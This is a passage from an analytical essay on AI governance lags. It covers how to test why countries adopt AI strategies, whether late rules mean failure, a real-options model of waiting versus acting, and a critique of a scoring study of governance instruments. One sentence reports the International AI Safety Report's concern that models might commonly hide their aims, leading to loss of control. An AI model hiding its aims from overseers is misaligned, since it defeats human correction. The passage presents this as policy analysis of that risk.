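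The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, so it could have influenced only the national strategies published later. Mauritius had published its strategy in 2018, so any influence between those two documents must have run from Mauritius to the union. Both may instead have drawn on older strategies from elsewhere. Similar content is also weak evidence about timing, since a government can decide to write a strategy for its own reasons and then borrow the text.

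### How to separate the causes

Event history analysis, the method that Berry and Berry used for state lotteries, could test these explanations against each other. The researcher makes one record for each country in each month until that country publishes a strategy. The analysis then estimates p, the probability that a country without a strategy publishes one that month:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁M + b₂A + b₃N + other factors

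M stands for recent advances in AI models, A for searches about AI in that country during the previous months, and N for the share of similar countries that already have a strategy. The other factors would include income, population and the quality of the civil service. Each b measures how much its factor changes the odds when the others stay the same. A clearly positive b₃, the coefficient on N, would suggest that countries copy similar ones.

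Small changes in a country's monthly chance of publishing an AI strategy add up over time. A country with a 1% chance each month has a 21% chance of publishing within two years. If strategies in neighbouring countries doubled the monthly odds, the two-year chance would be 38%.

The effect of models is the hardest to isolate, because M is the same for every country in a given month. ChatGPT's release coincided with other worldwide changes in late 2022, and its effect cannot be separated from theirs. The way around this is to compare countries with different levels of exposure. If models themselves affect policy, the release should have had a larger effect on governments in countries where many people have jobs that chatbots can help with, or where ChatGPT was available from the first day.

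Public attention to AI, measured by searches, varies by country, but a government's announcement that it is writing a strategy also makes people search for AI, so only searches from before the announcement should count. Similar countries may also adopt strategies at the same time without copying each other, for instance because the World Bank advised them all in the same year. Comparing peer groups such as neighbours, trading partners and countries with the same advisers would help to show which connection matters.

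There are enough strategies to try this. A common rule of thumb asks for about ten events per factor, so 95 strategies would support a model with nine or so. Binding rules are much rarer. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty middle powers and found that only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide duties in force for developers of general-purpose models. Adding China would give three cases, which is too few to separate the effects of three causes.

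Nobody seems to have published an analysis comparing national AI strategies with the growth of models, and Faveri and Bhasin describe the causes of convergence between the strategies as "underexplored". They recorded the year of each strategy while building their dataset. Other researchers would need the full list of dates, preferably with months, because a strategy dated only "2022" could have come out before or after ChatGPT.

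## Whether a long lag means that governance is failing

Even if better data confirmed that governments usually take several years to adopt binding rules for a new kind of AI model, the conclusion that governance is failing would still depend on four premises: the policy came late, nothing else governed the technology in the meantime, earlier action would have been better, and the rule works. An ineffective rule would not have helped if it had come sooner. A lag study provides evidence about the first premise but very little about the other three.

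### Late compared with what

A rule is late only if people needed it by some earlier date, and a new technology does not always create such a need. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener, which saved time but required no change in the law. Railways did require new law because they made new conduct and new dangers possible, but nobody needed that law before anyone could build a railway.

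When a rule is due therefore depends on the danger it addresses. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. But for the danger that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, it may be better to measure the lag from 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out such help. The EU's duties may therefore be roughly on time for this danger but years late for others.

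*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), a post on the American technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, argues that technology cannot get ahead of society because innovation can only go as fast as society adapts to it. This may be true of inventions that people have to fit into their work and homes. It is less convincing for chatbots, which at least 700 million people were using every week by early 2026. It also does not account for people harmed by technology they never chose to adopt, such as the victims of AI-generated scams.

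### What governed the technology in the meantime

A study that looks only for AI laws treats AI as ungoverned until the first one passed. Bennett Moses objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this implies that the progress of both can be measured. She instead asks what legal problems a new technology creates, and identifies four kinds. The older examples in the table are hers.

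| Legal problem | Older example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New conduct needs a special law | Railways endangered workers and local communities | Developers release powerful models without testing them for dangerous abilities |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | Does data stored in a computer count as writing? | Does data protection law allow training on personal data? |
| An existing rule covers too much or too little | Critics said privacy law failed to protect people at risk of genetic disease | A compute threshold misses a small but capable model |
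| A rule rests on a fact that is no longer true | California's presumptions about who a child's father was, after paternity tests arrived | A bank accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity |

Most lag studies look for a kind of statute that is needed only when a technology requires a special law. Courts and regulators can often deal with uncertainty about an existing rule, as Italy's data protection authority did when it applied the GDPR to ChatGPT. If a rule is too narrow, a legislature can fix it with a short amendment that doesn't mention AI. Bennett Moses therefore judges the whole legal system, including its courts, agencies and law reform bodies, by whether it keeps treating technologies fairly and effectively as they change.

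*Does technology really outpace policy, and does it matter?* (Aspray and Doty, 2023) sets out twelve arguments that policy cannot keep up and seven criticisms of that view. The arguments in favour concern weaknesses in policymaking, mainly in the United States. These weaknesses can explain why a statute takes years, but they do not show that companies faced no legal constraints before it passed. China's quick rules for chatbots also suggest that the weaknesses may not apply elsewhere.

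Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, goes further and argues that law shapes technology from the start. *Making Order* (Jasanoff 2007) discusses *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium. The ruling in effect created a new kind of property and opened the way for investment in biotechnology, even though the Chief Justice wrote in it that law could no more stop scientific inquiry than King Canute could command the tides. Jasanoff also points out that judges tend to present new ideas as old ones, because they have to justify their decisions by existing rules and precedents. A dataset of new laws will miss much of this legal change.

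Law also affects what companies build and where they sell it. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, Jasanoff names intellectual property and liability as two ways it does this. In AI, data protection law has apparently delayed some releases in Europe. On this view, AI has always developed under the law, so it makes little sense to ask when the law began to apply to it.

But law can shape a technology without protecting anyone from it. A patent rewards an invention whether or not the invention is safe. Jasanoff, in *Governing innovation*, accepts that regulation applies only after developers have made important design choices. Her argument shows that other laws already apply during the lag before the first AI law, but those laws may not have protected people from AI.

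Others argue that the existing law was mostly the right kind. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the law of contract, fraud and civil liability for harm is general enough to govern technologies that nobody foresaw when that law developed. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI at the US federal level alone. He also points to court cases on discrimination by algorithms and to the government's powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

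These examples are a good answer to the claim that AI is unregulated. But general law of this kind mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed and can identify who caused it. It is much less likely to cover dangers that arise before any user is harmed, such as a poorly secured model that criminals could steal or an untested model that a company uses internally. If the eventual harm is very large, compensation may also come too late or exceed what the company can pay.

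Liability can even discourage companies from looking for dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that if engineers describe possible design faults in emails, an opponent could use those emails in court. This gives companies a reason not to document risks unless the law requires it.

Whether anything besides new AI policy governed AI depends on the danger. Older law already covered fraud, discrimination and misuse of personal data, but much of the governance of dangers inside AI companies was voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, and only a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal duties.

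### Whether earlier action would have been better

A long lag may result from a sensible decision to wait. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that regulators have a similar option, since they can act now or keep the authority to act later, when they know more. He concludes that waiting is often the best response to a growing gap between technology and law.

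The argument depends on laws being hard to undo. Dickinson warns that early rules can lock in the designs of their time and protect large companies from smaller rivals. One of his examples is a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the main platforms, stopped operating in the state. Repealing such a law does not necessarily bring back the companies that left.

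An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be valuable. A government thinks there is a 40% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, all of which a strict rule adopted today would prevent. The rule costs 30 units whether or not the danger is real, and the government cannot recover any of that. Research will settle the question in a year, but by then a dangerous model will already have caused 10 of the 100 units of harm.

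If the government acts now, it prevents 40 units of harm on average at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 10. If it waits, it adopts the rule only if the danger is real. It then prevents 90 units at a cost of 30, for a net gain of 60. The danger has a 40% chance of being real, so waiting gains 24 units on average. That is 14 more than acting now, even though acting now also has a positive expected gain. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, describes the same result for investment, where a positive expected return is generally not enough to justify committing now if the decision is irreversible and its payoff uncertain.

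The result changes if the danger develops faster or the rule is easier to undo.

| Rule | Harm done during the wait | Cost of an unneeded rule | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 10 | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Permanent | 60 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Easy to repeal | 10 | 5 | 25 | 24 |
| Easy to repeal | 60 | 5 | 25 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, D the harm that a real danger does during the wait, and R the cost that the government cannot recover if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. Provided the rule would still be worth adopting after the wait, acting now is better when

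p × D > (1 − p) × R

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected waste from acting too soon. With D at 10 and R at 30, the government should act now only if it thinks the danger is more than 75% likely. If D rises to 60 or R falls to 5, that threshold drops to one third.

People who warn against waiting, as Bengio and colleagues do in one half of their "evidence dilemma", usually assume a large D. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of this warning, that sudden leaps in capability could "even make mitigation impossible". If mitigation became impossible in the example, D would be the full 100 units, so waiting would be worth nothing, while acting now would still be worth 10.

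The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the dilemma to the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. It warns that if progress is extremely rapid and models commonly hide their aims, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to do the necessary research and build up regulators. But it also says policymakers should weigh the downsides of preparing for a risk that may never materialise.

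Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes a position between the two. The 2025 paper accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms. It still defers some risks, on the expectation that researchers will foresee them in time if safety research speeds up alongside AI. The argument for deferring those risks fails if this assumption about speed is wrong.

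The two sides also worry about different irreversible outcomes. Rinehart and Dickinson emphasise rules that are hard to undo. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, emphasises irreversible damage and says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses this principle in relation to AI. Critics reply that the benefits lost through regulation are more certain than the harms it might prevent. Both kinds of irreversibility can be present at once, and the inequality compares them.

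Waiting also has no advantage unless useful information arrives. If the research in the example settled nothing, the government would face the same choice a year later, when 10 units of harm could already have occurred. Adopting the rule then would be worth 6 units on average, compared with 10 for adopting it at once.

Casper and colleagues argue that information about AI risks often won't become public on its own, because companies choose what to disclose. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Thin evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but in their view it is a reason to require reports and tests immediately. They list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their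 count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Requiring companies to report is a third choice between acting and waiting, like the pilot projects in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. Suppose that research in the example could settle the question only with company reports, and that requiring them reduced the payoff by 2 units. Reporting first and deciding later would then be worth 22. Critics object that such duties burden developers and lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this, and that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. They probably overstate their case when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since paperwork burdens small companies more.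 A threshold that exempts those companies would reduce the problem.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that waiting is wrong in any particular case.

Rinehart cites existing law in response to the objection that the risks are too high to wait, and says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". If so, a government that waits needs a way to detect these risks, which supports the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues propose.

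A researcher can check whether a government that delayed was keeping its options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work in which a delay counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a genuine decision still to be made. For AI policy, the evidence could be a regulator with powers it can use quickly, a published date for reviewing the question and somebody collecting data in the meantime. A legislature that never got to the bill would have none of these.

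Past lags show how long a government needs once it decides to act. The EU AI Act took more than 39 months from proposal to entry into force. A legislature that expects to need that long cannot safely wait for conclusive evidence of a danger that may arrive within two years.

### Whether the rule works

A law's dates don't show what it requires, whether anyone enforces it or what it achieves. *Regulation Is a Verb* (Coglianese, 2023) presents regulation as something that should change behaviour and improve outcomes. Regulation can therefore be judged by the regulator's activities, the behaviour of regulated companies and the outcomes for the public. When Italy's authority acted against OpenAI, its order was an activity, OpenAI's new age check was a change in behaviour, and any improvement in children's safety would be an outcome.

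Most lags are measured up to a government activity, usually the adoption of a law or the start of its duties. Esty (2015) argues that regulation should be judged by its results, such as cleaner air and water in the case of an environmental agency, rather than by laws passed, rules written or staff hired. Equivalent measures for AI might be losses to AI-assisted fraud or the number of serious incidents.

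Even a good measure of outcomes does not show what caused them. Reported AI incidents rose in 2025, for example, while several new AI laws took effect. The laws may have failed, they may have prevented an even larger rise, or new reporting duties may have revealed more incidents. *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* (Coglianese, 2023) recommends measuring the problem that the rule was meant to solve and making comparisons as close as possible to a laboratory experiment. Compute thresholds might allow this, because a researcher could compare developers just above and just below them, though there may be too few developers in either group.

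In an essay in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese observes that governments often analyse the likely effects of rules before adopting them but pay remarkably little attention to the actual effects afterwards. Such checks are feasible, as Morgenstern (2017) showed in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* by making 34 comparisons between predictions about environmental rules and later estimates of their effects. The predictions had slightly overestimated both costs and benefits, although the cases may not be typical.

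A rule can also stop working after a good start. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works on obsolete laws and identifies four ways that changed circumstances can undermine a rule. People may stop obeying or enforcing it, obeying it may no longer achieve its aim, the aim may disappear, or the rule may begin to do harm. A compute threshold could fail in the second way if every developer complied but the most dangerous models fell below it. This failure would not change the threshold's lag, which could even be negative if the rule had been adopted early.

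### Scoring what the rules cover

In 2026 a researcher tried to measure the governance gap directly, in a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The researcher compared 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety frameworks of AI companies, against 29 kinds of risk.

Each instrument received a score from 0 to 3 for each risk. A 0 means the text does not mention the risk, and a 1 means it mentions the risk but does nothing about it. A 2 means it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and a 3 means these are backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

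The 609 scores averaged 0.64. The best-covered group of risks, alignment and control (whether AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control), averaged only 1.04. Economic and systemic risks averaged lowest, at 0.30. With the 29 risks combined into eight groups, 58% of the results were 0 and only 2% were 3.

Company frameworks scored above the EU AI Act on some of the risks that most concern safety researchers. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the Act, and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 0.5 for the Act. But Anthropic's framework scored only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's scored 0. The author suggests that companies write detailed rules where safety also serves their commercial interests. A company can also rewrite its own framework, which it cannot do with the Act.

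Low averages do not necessarily mean poor coverage. If one law dealt fully with a risk and scored 3, and the other 20 instruments ignored it, the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, although people in that law's jurisdiction might be well protected. Recording the strongest binding provision for each risk in each country would be more informative. The comparison also leaves out most general law, so it cannot show that nothing else governed these risks. The author acknowledges that a score of 3 does not mean that a rule works.

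The scores are one person's judgement, and at least one of the published results seems to be wrong. According to the post, no company framework scored 3 on any individual risk, but it also gives a group score of 2.3. If group scores are averages of whole-number scores, as they appear to be, a 2.3 requires at least one 3. The author published the reasoning and excerpts behind the scores and invited corrections. Other people should score the same texts independently before anyone relies on the exact figures.

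The post also concludes that the lag is growing, because the EU AI Act took about three years from proposal to enforcement while AI went from GPT-4 to autonomous agents in about two. These are the durations of two different processes, so they cannot show a trend. The finding that many instruments mention risks without addressing them is better supported and does not depend on dates.

### What a measured lag can support

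The table sorts common conclusions by how much a lag supports them, assuming that the researcher has defined both events and checked their dates. "No" means that even a perfectly measured lag would not support the conclusion.

| Conclusion | Does the lag support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A binding duty began 32 months after a named release | Yes | None |
| One government reached the same legal stage before another | Yes, with the same technical event and definitions | None |
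| A country went at least 37 months without a certain kind of rule | Yes | None |
| Governments usually take several years | Only with further evidence | Many separate decisions, including open cases, selected without regard to policy |
| The lag is growing | Only with further evidence | Lags measured in the same way over many years, with equal follow-up |
| A model's release caused the policy | Only with further evidence | Comparisons between countries with different exposure to the model |
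| People had no legal protection in the meantime | Only with further evidence | A check of general law and of what regulators did with it |
| The government should have acted sooner | Only with further evidence | What it knew at the time, the harm done during the wait and the cost of a mistaken rule |
| The rule works | No | Changes in behaviour and outcomes that the rule caused |
| The country with the shorter lag has better rules | No | A comparison of their content, enforcement and effects |
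| Governance is adequate today | No | A standard for what the technology requires, and evidence on whether governance meets it |
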